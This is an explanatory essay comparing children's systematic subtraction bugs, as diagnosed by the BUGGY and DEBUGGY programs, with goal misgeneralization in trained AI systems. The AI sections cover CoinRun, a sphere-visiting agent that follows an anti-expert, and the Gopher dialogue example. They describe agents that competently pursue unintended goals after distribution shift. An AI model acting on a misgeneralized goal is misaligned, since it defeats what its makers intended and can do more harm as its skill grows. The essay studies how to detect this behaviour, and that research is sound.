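# Telling a wrong rule from random error: children's arithmetic bugs and goal misgeneralization in AI

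## Random errors, wrong rules and wrong goals

A wrong answer can happen by chance, as when someone who knows that 7 − 3 is 4 writes 5. It can also come from carefully following a wrong rule. Psychologists and computer scientists who studied children's subtraction in the 1970s and 1980s developed ways to tell these apart. AI researchers now have a similar problem with trained systems. A system may fail in a new situation because it cannot handle it, or because it is competently doing something its makers did not intend.

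Suppose a child writes 305 − 117 = 98 and 315 − 117 = 198. The second answer is right, but the first should be 188. A child who consistently follows one faulty rule, which fails only when borrowing from a column with a zero on top, would give both answers. A teacher marking the page would probably conclude instead that the child can subtract and was careless once. If the child was following the faulty rule, both parts of that conclusion are wrong.

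### Bugs and slips

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a child's errors systematic "if there exists a procedure that produces his erroneous answers". A bug is a precisely stated wrong variant of the correct procedure. If a child has a certain bug, we can predict which problems the child will get wrong and which digits the child will write. A slip is an unsystematic error in which the child does something unintended, and it may not recur on the next problem of the same kind. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives the example 7 − 3 = 5 and points out that experts make slips too and that the usual explanation is "noise" in human thinking.

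Read literally, the criterion for systematic errors is too easy to meet. "Subtract correctly, except that 305 − 117 is 98" is a procedure, and it produces the child's answers. Brown and VanLehn avoid this problem partly because nearly all the wrong procedures they found were small changes to the right one. They also say a bug exists only if it generates the answers to an entire test, and this requirement is probably the more important safeguard. A child could write hundreds of wrong numbers under 305 − 117, so a rule is very unlikely to predict 98 in advance, and then the exact wrong answers to the next two problems, by luck. For instance, the same child should answer 406 − 128 with 188, not the correct 278. A child with a different bug, who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, would have written 212 and 202 for the original pair, so even two answers are enough to rule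 out that bug.

Real tests are messier, because children with bugs also make slips. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, promises a match "digit for digit" only for a student who makes no unintentional mistakes. One misremembered number fact breaks the match, and somebody then has to decide how many such breaks a diagnosis can survive. (Brown, VanLehn and their colleagues gave much of this work to two computer programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY.)

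Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, compared a model of written subtraction with more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds. They concluded that many of the errors came from incorrect strategies rather than misremembered number facts, and that simple changes to the model, such as leaving out a rule, accounted for most of these strategies. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that diagnostic programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children analysed. These findings are compatible. A child whom the programs cannot diagnose may be making slips, but may also be following a rule that nobody has written down, or may lack one step of the procedure and improvise differently each time. So failing to find a rule is only weak evidence that the errors are random.

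VanLehn stresses that bugs are a notation for systematic errors and do not explain them. A teacher who has diagnosed a child's bug can predict what the child will write next, but still doesn't know how the child acquired the bug.

### Failing capably and failing incapably

The makers of a machine learning system usually give it many examples, or let it practise, and adjust it until it scores well, rather than writing out its procedure. The training distribution is the range of situations the system meets during this process and how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift means that the situations it meets later differ from these, and a system that did well in training may then do badly.

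In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separate two ways this can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program (the "agent") learns to choose actions that earn reward. In capability misgeneralization, the agent fails to do anything sensible after a shift. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one its makers used in training, so it earns little of the training reward. Their best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun, where an agent that had always found a coin at the far end of the level kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

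A single agent can show both failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is capability misgeneralization. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and kept following its new partner, even though it could observe the penalties it received. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent had learned to follow its partner, which in training had always worked as well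 as visiting the spheres in the right order.

Shah and colleagues turn this into a definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new situation, three conditions hold:

- the system is capable of what its makers intended;
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal;
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

"Capable" here provisionally means that the system would do the task well with a better prompt or a small amount of further training, compared with what learning the task from scratch would take. This requirement excludes systems that pursue the wrong goal because they are unable to achieve the right one. Langosco and colleagues do not impose it, so some failures would count as goal misgeneralization under their definition but not under that of Shah and colleagues.

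### Not random, following a rule, having a goal

There are three claims we might make about an error: that it isn't random, that it comes from following a wrong rule, and that it comes from pursuing a wrong goal. Each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is that the errors are not random. Repetition supports it: the tester gives the same problem again, or a different one with the same structure, and sees whether the error comes back. This says very little about competence. An agent that gets stuck in the same place every time its view is upside down is failing in a perfectly regular way, and nobody would say that it is pursuing anything. (Shah and colleagues put "random" in quotation marks when they write about such failures, with good reason.)

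To support the stronger claim that the errors follow a stated rule, someone has to write the rule down and use it to predict new answers, including the correct ones. For example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before the answer. The rule "ask at least one question before answering" fits both the error and the correct answers.

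The strongest claim is that the rule amounts to a goal. A subtraction rule specifies what to write in each column, whereas a system with a goal should reach the same outcome by different actions when circumstances change. A child's bug doesn't support this claim, because it describes only the steps, and the child presumably wants the right answer, as the teacher does. Gopher's question is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues list it as a misgeneralized goal, and it fits their definition, which requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. They say explicitly that the definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Someone who means more than this by "goal" could reply that the model had picked up the format of ten sample dialogues, and the experiment would not settle the disagreement.

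Langosco and colleagues have a formal test that asks for more. Call the path that a system takes through its environment τ. They compare how probable τ is on two hypotheses, that the system is an agent directed at some goal *R*, or that it is a "device" running some fixed policy *d* that is not optimized for anything:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | *R*) P(*R*), summed over the possible goals

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | *d*) P(*d*), summed over the possible policies

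P(*R*) and P(*d*) are prior probabilities, fixed before anyone sees the path. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent hypothesis gives its paths the higher probability on average.

The researchers tried this in a small grid world where the possible goals were the squares the agent could reach. They report negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a more probable path. A policy that kept going to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, which gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which gave a probability of about 0.07 that it was an agent. On its original route, that policy would have looked just as purposeful as the other,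 and it had to be started somewhere else to show that it had no goal.

The test works in the grid world because researchers can list every candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful prior probabilities over goals are hard to choose in general, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. So for most trained systems, the formula is more useful for describing what the evidence would have to show than for gathering that evidence.

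### Why the difference matters

Slips and wrong rules need different remedies. More practice with number facts should make a child's slips rarer, but it would not correct the rule that produced the 98.

An AI system with a wrong goal could do more harm as it becomes more skilled. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with a system that plans using two learned models. One, the world model, predicts what state of the world will follow from an action, and the other, the reward model, predicts how much reward that state will bring. The system picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. If it makes mistakes because it predicts the consequences of its actions badly, a better world model will tend to correct them. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model helps the system plan more competently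 towards the wrong outcome, so an improvement that normally helps in new situations may be useless or harmful.

Ngo and colleagues offer this argument, which assumes a simplified design, as a source of intuitions. Many systems don't separate predicting the world from valuing it so cleanly. Still, the agent among the coloured spheres behaved much as the argument would suggest. It competently followed the anti-expert and earned a large negative score, when doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned it 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence brings only the risk of accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. This seems to understate how bad accidents can be, but the asymmetry is real, because an agent that acts competently can keep moving in the bad direction.

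Training in a different set of situations may help with a wrong goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, which left it with fewer apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal appeared to lie between the intended one and collecting only shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem. The agent trained on short episodes was already good at collecting things, but its training had lacked situations in which collecting shields wasted time.

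All this assumes that an observer can tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that this is easy outside the laboratory and argues that behaviour alone cannot show which goal, if any, a system has learned. This is a serious objection to the claim about goals, at least for anyone who thinks a goal must be something inside the system. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the errors follow a rule, because that claim is about behaviour.

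Hadshar also argues that a wrong goal will often look like plain incompetence. The example is a system that learned from medical images to treat tumours with rulers beside them as malignant. On more varied images it fails to predict malignancy, so anyone looking at its accuracy would rightly call it a poor diagnostician, even though it may be good at detecting rulers. But an accuracy score only measures how many mistakes the system makes, not whether they follow a pattern. If the system is tracking rulers, it should call harmless growths malignant when a ruler is in the picture and miss malignant ones when there is none. A tester could check for this pattern by choosing images of both kinds.

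## BUGGY and DEBUGGY: finding the rule behind a child's wrong answers

Someone has to think of a wrong rule before anyone can test whether a child is following it. In the 1970s John Seely Brown, Richard Burton and their colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began writing children's wrong rules as computer programs. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a child whose teacher believed for much of a school year that the child did arithmetic at random. One of the child's answers was 923 + 481 = 114. The researchers also thought the child was erratic until they found the rule. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, the child wrote down the digit that should have been carried and forgot the units digit. So 2 + 8 = 10 became 1, and 9 + 4 = 13 also became 1.

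The same rule caused errors in word problems and multiplication. A word problem about a car journey required adding 2975 and 1828, which makes 4803, but the child answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the child had trouble with word problems too. To multiply 68 × 46, the child worked column by column, as if adding, and again kept only the carried digits. The child wrote the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48 in the ones column and the 2 from 6 × 4 = 24 in the tens column, which gave 24.

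### Subtraction as a network of small procedures

Brown and Burton represented errors like these by breaking a skill down into a "procedural network". Each node is a small procedure with a purpose, and the links show which procedures use which others. The top procedure in the subtraction network subtracts one whole number from another. It uses procedures for setting out the problem and working through the columns. The column procedure uses one for borrowing, which uses one for crossing out a zero and writing 9. The nodes at the bottom are single number facts, such as 15 − 7 = 8.

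A node can also hold faulty versions of its procedure, and the network had an average of two or three for each correct version. The network subtracts correctly when it uses only correct versions, but if a researcher switches in a faulty one, it produces the answers a child with that bug would write. Several larger procedures can share a smaller one, so a fault in the smaller one can spoil both a child's addition and multiplication.

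The effect of such a change is hard to predict by hand. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with 15300 − 9522, where the correct answer is 5778, and list more than twenty wrong answers that bugs in their network produce. A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 14222. One who borrows without reducing the next digit gets 16888, and one who writes zero whenever the top digit is zero gets 5800.

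Brown and Burton's 1978 paper on diagnosing these bugs used a data set of about 1,300 students and 20,000 test items. Orey (1987), in *Error Patterns*, reports 1,325 students and a 15-problem test, which makes 19,875 answers.

### Borrow-Across-Zero, step by step

The child who wrote 305 − 117 = 98 and 315 − 117 = 198 has a bug that researchers call Borrow-Across-Zero. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes it as the correct procedure with one step deleted, the step that changes the zero to a nine. On 305 − 117 it works like this:

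1. In the units column, 5 is smaller than 7, so the child needs to borrow.
2. The tens digit is 0, so the child moves on to the hundreds and changes the 3 to a 2.
3. The child should now change the 0 to a 9, but leaves it as it is.
4. The units column becomes 15 − 7 = 8, which is right.
5. The tens column is 0 − 1, so the child borrows again and changes the 2 in the hundreds to a 1. This gives 10 − 1 = 9, where the correct procedure gives 9 − 1 = 8.
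6. The hundreds column is 1 − 1 = 0, where the correct procedure gives 2 − 1 = 1.

The answer is 98, because the child has taken two hundreds from the 3 instead of one. On 315 − 117, the child borrows from the 1 in the tens column, leaving 0, and then borrows from the 3 in the ordinary way to subtract the tens. The child never has to borrow across a zero, so the missing step doesn't affect the result, and the child gets the correct answer, 198.

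A teacher could say, less precisely, that this child hasn't mastered borrowing from zero. VanLehn points out that this description is also testable, since it predicts that the child will miss 305 − 117 and get 315 − 117 right. But several different bugs fit this prediction. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) lists the eleven most common subtraction bugs. Smaller-From-Larger is first with 124 occurrences, and Borrow-Across-Zero is third with 51. Two others also involve zeros. In Stops-Borrow-At-Zero, the child adds ten to the column that needs it but doesn't take it from another column. In Borrow-From-Zero, the child changes the 0 to a 9 but doesn't reduce the digit to its left. The table shows the answers that these rules and one other produce.

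| Rule | 305 − 117 | 315 − 117 | 702 − 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure | 188 | 198 | 594 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 98 | 198 | 504 |
| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | 198 | 198 | 604 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | 288 | 198 | 694 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 298 | 208 | 604 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 212 | 202 | 606 |

If we only mark answers right or wrong, the three bugs that involve zeros look identical. A child with any one of them would miss the same six problems on one of VanLehn's 20-problem tests. But the bugs produce different answers to 305 − 117 (98, 198 and 288), so that one problem is enough to tell them apart.

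Predicting a child's exact wrong answer is also stronger evidence than predicting only whether the child will miss the problem, because it is much harder to do by luck. Someone tossing a coin would be right half the time about whether the child will miss it.

### Choosing problems that separate the rules

The problem 305 − 117 is good for telling the six rules in the table apart because each rule gives a different answer. 702 − 108 is less useful, since a child who writes 604 could have either of two bugs.

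People often choose poor test problems when they already have a rule in mind. Brown and colleagues saw this in BUGGY, a game they built for teachers (their first diagnostic program had the same name). The computer simulated a student with a bug, and the teachers gave it addition problems until they thought they had found the rule. They then had to predict the student's answers to five new problems. Where possible, the game chose three that the student would get wrong and two that the student would get right.

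One team began with the example 17 + 5 = 13. They tried two similar problems, one of which was 18 + 6, and decided that the student was adding the carried digit back into the column it came from. This fits the example, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3. The first of the five test problems was 21 + 39, for which their rule gives 51, but the computer answered 15. They then tried 51 + 1707, and it answered 21.

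Adding up every digit in the problem fits all of these answers, since 1 + 7 + 5 = 13 and 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15. Both rules give 15 for 18 + 6, so the team could not have discovered their mistake from that problem. Brown and colleagues say that continuing to choose problems like the first example is generally a poor strategy. They add that a real teacher who had stopped at that point would have started correcting a fault the student did not have.

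### Two bugs at once

Children often have more than one bug. In VanLehn's eight-problem example of a child with Borrow-Across-Zero, two of the errors need another explanation. The child writes 34 − 14 = 24 instead of 20, and 251 − 47 = 244 instead of 204. These errors come from a second bug, called Diff-N-N=N. When the top and bottom digits of a column are equal, the child writes that digit in the answer instead of zero. The units column of 34 − 14 is 4 − 4, and the tens column of 251 − 47 becomes 4 − 4 after borrowing turns the 5 into a 4.

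The two bugs can affect the same column. In 305 − 117, Borrow-Across-Zero leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds column. If Diff-N-N=N applies there too, the child writes 1 instead of nothing, and the answer is 198 instead of 98. Diff-N-N=N alone would not change the answer, because the correct procedure for this problem never produces a column with two equal digits. A tester who tried one bug at a time would find that neither predicts 198. Stops-Borrow-At-Zero does predict it, so the tester might diagnose a bug the child does not have. Adding 34 − 14 to the test would help, because a child whose only bug is Stops-Borrow-At-Zero gets it right.

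VanLehn's child seems not to have applied Diff-N-N=N in the leftmost column. In 306 − 138, another of the eight problems, Borrow-Across-Zero again leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds. Applied literally, the two rules give 178, but the child wrote 78. A version of Diff-N-N=N that leaves out the leftmost column fits all eight answers digit for digit. A child might well treat that column differently, since nobody writes a zero at the front of an answer.

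One bug can also prevent another from having any effect. Suppose a child has both Smaller-From-Larger and a bug called 0−N=0, which means writing zero whenever the top digit is zero. The problems 50 − 28 and 712 − 56 have the correct answers 22 and 656. The bugs change them as follows:

- With 0−N=0 alone, the answers are 30 and 706.
- With Smaller-From-Larger alone, they are 38 and 744.
- With both, they are 30 and 744.

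In the second problem, 0−N=0 alone causes an error because borrowing turns the 1 in the tens column into a 0. A child who also has Smaller-From-Larger never borrows, so the 1 stays a 1. To work out what two bugs will do together, a person or program therefore has to run the combined procedure rather than list the errors each bug causes alone.

Burton used "hiding" for cases where a bug belongs to the best combination but shows no sign of itself when considered alone. Scott's *MADLab* defines a broader term, "bug masking", for every case where there is no simple relationship between having a bug in the combination and how well the combination performs.

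### How DEBUGGY searched

The earlier diagnostic program, BUGGY, handled pairs of bugs by brute force. Its 55 bugs make 3,025 pairs, counting each order separately and allowing a bug to pair with itself. Before any child took the test, the computer worked out the answers that each bug and pair would produce and arranged them in a tree. Each problem was a fork in the tree, and a child's answers determined the path to a diagnosis. But Burton had found by hand that some students had four bugs at once. Counted the same way, combinations of four bugs number more than nine million, which was far too many to work out in advance.

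DEBUGGY, which Burton described in 1982, built combinations of bugs only as it needed them. It first picked a small set of perhaps ten bugs that each matched some of the child's answers. It then combined these into pairs, ran each pair through the test, and kept the pairs that matched best. It kept combining these until the match stopped improving. This let it diagnose four or five bugs in one child.

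This search could miss a combination if one of the bugs matched nothing by itself, as Diff-N-N=N does on 305 − 117. Burton therefore gave DEBUGGY a list of bugs that others often mask, which the program tried in pairs even without direct evidence for them. Scott later studied masking in the errors of students learning Prolog, a programming language. A simple search that repeatedly made the best single change was good enough for the vast majority of these diagnoses. This is mildly reassuring about DEBUGGY's method, but Scott's cases were too easy to show whether masking makes diagnosis harder.

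An interactive version, IDEBUGGY, chose its problems during the test. It took all the diagnoses that still fitted the child's answers and tried to construct a subtraction problem that would have a different answer under each one. This search could keep the child waiting, so the program limited it and used the best problem it had found. IDEBUGGY could reach an accurate diagnosis with far fewer problems than a fixed test.

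### When is a match good enough?

Because children with bugs also make slips, DEBUGGY did not require a rule to fit every answer. It included a model of slips, which Burton had adjusted while analysing thousands of students' work. According to Orey, the program classed a child as consistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent, depending on how many answers matched the best diagnosis.

VanLehn applied a stricter standard to tests completed by a computer model of a learner, because the model made no slips. A diagnosis counted as perfect if it reproduced every answer, and as "almost perfect" if it failed on one problem out of 20. For real students, VanLehn used DEBUGGY to determine whether a bug had occurred, even though human experts could make more diagnoses. VanLehn's reason was that hopes about which bugs would turn up could influence the author of a theory but not the program.

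How much tolerance is safe depends on how easily a rule could match by luck. Suppose a child gets eight problems wrong, and the errors are really random. Suppose also that any given rule has a 1 in 10 chance of predicting each wrong answer, independently of the others. The chance that one rule, chosen in advance, predicts all eight is

(1/10)⁸ = 1 in 100 million.

But DEBUGGY did not choose one rule in advance. By the end of the largest study its list held 103 bugs, which make 103 × 102 / 2 = 5,253 different pairs. That gives 5,356 candidates, each with its own chance of a lucky match. Adding these chances together gives

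5,356 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1 in 19,000.

This is still a small risk, and even in a study of a thousand children we would expect no lucky matches. But it rises to about 1 in 260 if a rule may fail on one of the eight wrong answers, and to about 1 in 8 if it may fail on two, at which point a diagnosis is not worth much. Including every set of three bugs would add 176,851 candidates and raise the risk of a lucky match on all eight answers to about 1 in 550.

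The 1 in 10 is a guess. Children's errors are not spread evenly over all the possible wrong answers, since a slip often changes only one digit. If the chance of a match were 1 in 5 for each answer, the risk with bugs and pairs would be about 1 in 73. But the calculation ignores the problems the child got right, and lucky matches are rarer when a rule has to predict those too. Many of the pairs also share a bug and give the same answers, so adding up their chances overstates the total.

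A child who makes few errors is also harder to diagnose with confidence than one who makes many. With only three wrong answers, we would expect about five of the 5,356 candidates to match them all by luck, though the correct answers would rule some of these out.

None of this accounts for the possibility that the child is following a different rule that happens to give the same answers on this test. Errors from such a rule aren't random, so the matches aren't independent, and eight matches may be hardly more convincing than two. The best protection is a test that includes problems on which the rules give different answers. A test with many problems like 702 − 108 but none like 305 − 117 or 315 − 117 would never separate Stops-Borrow-At-Zero from Borrow-No-Decrement, however long it was.

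### The Southbay results

VanLehn reports on DEBUGGY's analysis of work by 1,013 students in the Southbay study. Their schools taught subtraction from the middle of second grade to the end of fourth, and the researchers chose classes from across this period. Teachers handed out 20-problem tests, and the students worked alone without a time limit. The researchers used several versions of the test so that students would gain nothing by copying from a neighbour.

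| DEBUGGY's diagnosis | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98 | 10% |
| Slips only | 198 | 20% |
| One or more bugs | 340 | 34% |
| Could not be analysed | 377 | 37% |

Among the 915 students who made errors, DEBUGGY found bugs in 37% and could not analyse 41%. That 41% is a little below the half that Orey and Burton report for diagnostic programs generally. The results strongly support the claim that many children follow wrong rules, but they don't show that such rules cause most wrong answers.

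Diagnoses are more secure when dozens of children show the same bug, because it is unlikely that all of them matched it by chance. With a smaller group added, DEBUGGY found bugs in 375 students, who had 134 different sets of bugs, and 99 of those sets occurred in only one student. For each of those 99 sets, the only evidence for the combination is one 20-problem test, even if its separate bugs are common.

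The "slips only" group may also include some children with bugs. A wrong rule that affects just one or two of the 20 problems would produce only one or two errors, as would a few slips.

According to VanLehn, so many students went undiagnosed mainly because they made too many slips. If a child has a bug but also gets several number facts wrong, the bug no longer matches the child's answers well enough. Accepting a looser match would have allowed some of these diagnoses, but, as the calculation shows, it would also have allowed many more that fit only by chance. Some of the other students changed from one bug to another during the test, whereas DEBUGGY looked for bugs that stayed the same throughout. Others did things that VanLehn found puzzling. DEBUGGY could combine the bugs on its list in new ways, but only human analysts could add a new bug.

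Orey makes the related criticism that children learn while they work, so a child who improves halfway through a test can appear inconsistent when a program fits one procedure to the whole test. This may not happen often. Orey notes that Young and O'Shea found such a change in only two of 51 tests in their study of ten-year-olds' subtraction.

Orey also objects that programs like DEBUGGY analyze only the written procedure and ignore whether the child understands subtraction. To examine this, Orey chose five eight-year-olds by their error patterns on VanLehn's test and interviewed each one individually. The interviews showed no clear connection with the error patterns, but five children are too few to settle the matter.

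VanLehn thought DEBUGGY would have diagnosed more students if the test had included more problems that repeated each other, which would have helped it identify slips. In a smaller study with such matched items, human analysts failed to diagnose 8% of the students, and DEBUGGY failed to diagnose 33% of the same group.

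## Training examples that fit two rules: Always-Borrow-Left and CoinRun

VanLehn found a likely source of one bug, Always-Borrow-Left, in the children's textbooks, which all introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. In this problem the child borrows from the 6, which is in both the next column to the left and the leftmost column. The examples don't show which of these facts matters.

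In a three-column problem the difference matters. On 365 − 109, the correct procedure borrows from the 6 and gives 256. A child with Always-Borrow-Left borrows from the 3:

1. The units column becomes 15 − 9 = 6, which is right.
2. The tens column is 6 − 0 = 6, where the correct procedure gives 5 − 0 = 5.
3. The hundreds column is 2 − 1 = 1, where the correct procedure gives 3 − 1 = 2.

The answer is 166. Six of the 375 students with bugs had this one. Buswell had listed it among children's bad habits in 1926, but according to VanLehn nobody had explained it.

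VanLehn's explanation is that a child who can't tell which description is right keeps both, and looks for a column that is next to the current one and also leftmost. In 365 − 109 no column fits, so the child gets stuck. VanLehn calls this an impasse. A child who is taking a test can't ask for help and has to improvise, which VanLehn calls a repair. Dropping "next to the current one" produces Always-Borrow-Left. Dropping "leftmost" produces the correct answer. A child can also skip the step and take nothing from any column, which gives 266 and is a separate bug, Borrow-No-Decrement-Except-Last. (One student did all three on a single test.)

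A later lesson on three-column problems shows that "leftmost" is irrelevant. But a child who takes a test before that lesson may borrow from the hundreds several times. VanLehn speculates that the child may then learn from this wrong work as if it were a teacher's example, and keep the bug. If the general account is right, teaching the two lessons together should make the bug rarer. VanLehn thought this would be an interesting experiment and expected some surprises.

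The same lessons contain another coincidence. When a two-column problem needs borrowing, the top digit in the tens column has to be larger than the bottom one, or the answer would be negative. VanLehn describes a bug in which children reduce the top digit of the next column only if it is larger than the digit below it. On 657 − 198 they write 469 instead of 459, because they don't reduce the 5, which is smaller than the 9 below it. Better two-column problems could not have prevented this, since every one that needs borrowing has the same property.

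VanLehn built these ideas into a computer model that learned from a sequence of lessons. It predicted 49 bugs, and 25 of them were among the 76 that researchers had observed. Another 17 seemed plausible, but 7 were so strange that VanLehn doubted any child would ever have them. Because the model accounts for about a third of the known bugs, the explanation of Always-Borrow-Left is more credible than one made up for a single error, but most bugs still need another explanation.

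### The rule that no child follows

A child could also conclude from the two-column lessons that you always borrow from the tens column. This rule gives the right answer to every problem in those lessons. It may also be close to what the child hears, since VanLehn thought "tens column" was probably the most common name for the place to borrow from. If children learned mainly by remembering the teacher's words, some of them should keep borrowing from the tens column in larger problems.

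The problem 365 − 109 would not reveal this rule, because the tens column is the right place to borrow from. A better problem is 365 − 192, where the tens column has to borrow. A child following the rule would reduce the 6 to 5, add ten to make 15, and leave the hundreds alone, getting 263 instead of 173.

| Rule | 65 − 19 | 365 − 109 | 365 − 192 | 4365 − 1192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: borrow from the next column | 46 | 256 | 173 | 3173 |
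| Always-Borrow-Left | 46 | 166 | 173 | 2273 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement-Except-Last | 46 | 266 | 173 | 3273 |
| Always borrow from the tens column | 46 | 256 | 263 | 3263 |

The four-column problem separates all four rules.

VanLehn reports that nobody had ever seen a child follow the tens-column rule, and that the project's teachers and diagnosticians thought nobody ever would. Researchers call this kind of conceivable rule a star bug. If the tens-column rule were as common as Always-Borrow-Left, we would expect about six cases among the 375 students, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 400. But unless somebody had added the rule to DEBUGGY's list, a child who followed it would have been among the hundreds of students the program could not analyse. The claim that no child follows the rule therefore depends partly on the judgement of the people who read those students' tests.

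If the examples allow the tens-column rule and children don't adopt it, something about the children must exclude it. The examples also allow many other rules. VanLehn estimated that the most detailed description of where to borrow would contain about 100 relations between parts of the problem. A learner could keep or drop each one, so roughly 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions fit the examples.

VanLehn proposed that children have biases when they choose among the rules that fit the examples. They notice which column is leftmost or rightmost, but not which is second from the right. When they describe where to borrow, they prefer the most detailed description that fits, which is why they keep both "next to the current one" and "leftmost". This preference needs a limit, or a child would get stuck whenever a problem appeared in a new place on the page. VanLehn therefore assumed that the description covers only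 the part of the problem the child needs to look at to find the correct digit.

VanLehn admitted he could not explain why children use these features and not others. Teachers' words might help explain it, since a remark that 6 is "too large" to take from 3 directs attention to the sizes of the digits. But by the same reasoning, the words "tens column" should direct children to the rule they never follow. The biases describe the observed bugs well, but it would be hard to use them to predict the errors of a different kind of learner.

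### A coin that was always at the end

Langosco and colleagues deliberately created a similar ambiguity. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the game. The agent was a neural network that received only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts.

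This variety taught the agent to deal with obstacles, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

The researchers measured two kinds of failure. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and tested for this mainly on levels with the coin at the end. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent reached the end but missed a coin that had been moved. Since an agent may run into a coin by accident, they also calculated how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed it slightly less often than that.

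Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. These scores are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

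A level where the coin lies on the agent's route is like 65 − 19 because both rules lead to the same result. Armstrong and colleagues also made an observation that is more informative than the average score. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible behind the agent.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but do not define how low the reward must be for a policy to count as misgeneralizing. This matters in CoinRun, where a score of 59% may not seem low on its own but is clearly low for an agent meant to look for coins, since chance alone gives 55.5%.

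The original experiments suggested an easy remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and also found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent later collected coins anywhere in the level. It had never seen a coin in the other 80%, so it had apparently learned something more general than a set of places to visit.

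### Go right, reach the wall or reach the end?

The test with the moved coin rules out "get the coin" as the agent's rule. It doesn't separate "go right" from "go to the wall", because in an ordinary level the agent does both, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. Theirs went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

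They also examined the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the actor, the part of the system that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no significant difference to the estimate. So the actor and critic had learned different things from the same levels, and neither had learned to look for the coin. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

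Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as reaching the end of the level, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats this description. If the end of the level is the wall, the result with the permeable wall counts against this description. But if the end is wherever the level stops, an agent trying to reach it would also pass through the wall and keep going. A level whose end is on the left would separate "reach the end" from "go right", but Langosco and colleagues did not test one. Even that test might not settle the question, since an agent that had only played from left to right might not know how to play in the other direction.

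The wall test is also problematic as evidence about the agent's goal. In training, the game ended when the agent got the coin beside the wall, so it never had to learn what to do after that or how to turn back. "Go right" is still the best short description of its behaviour, because it predicts all 114 cases. But these results don't establish that the agent had a goal of reaching the right-hand side, in the sense that it would find another way there if its usual way were blocked.

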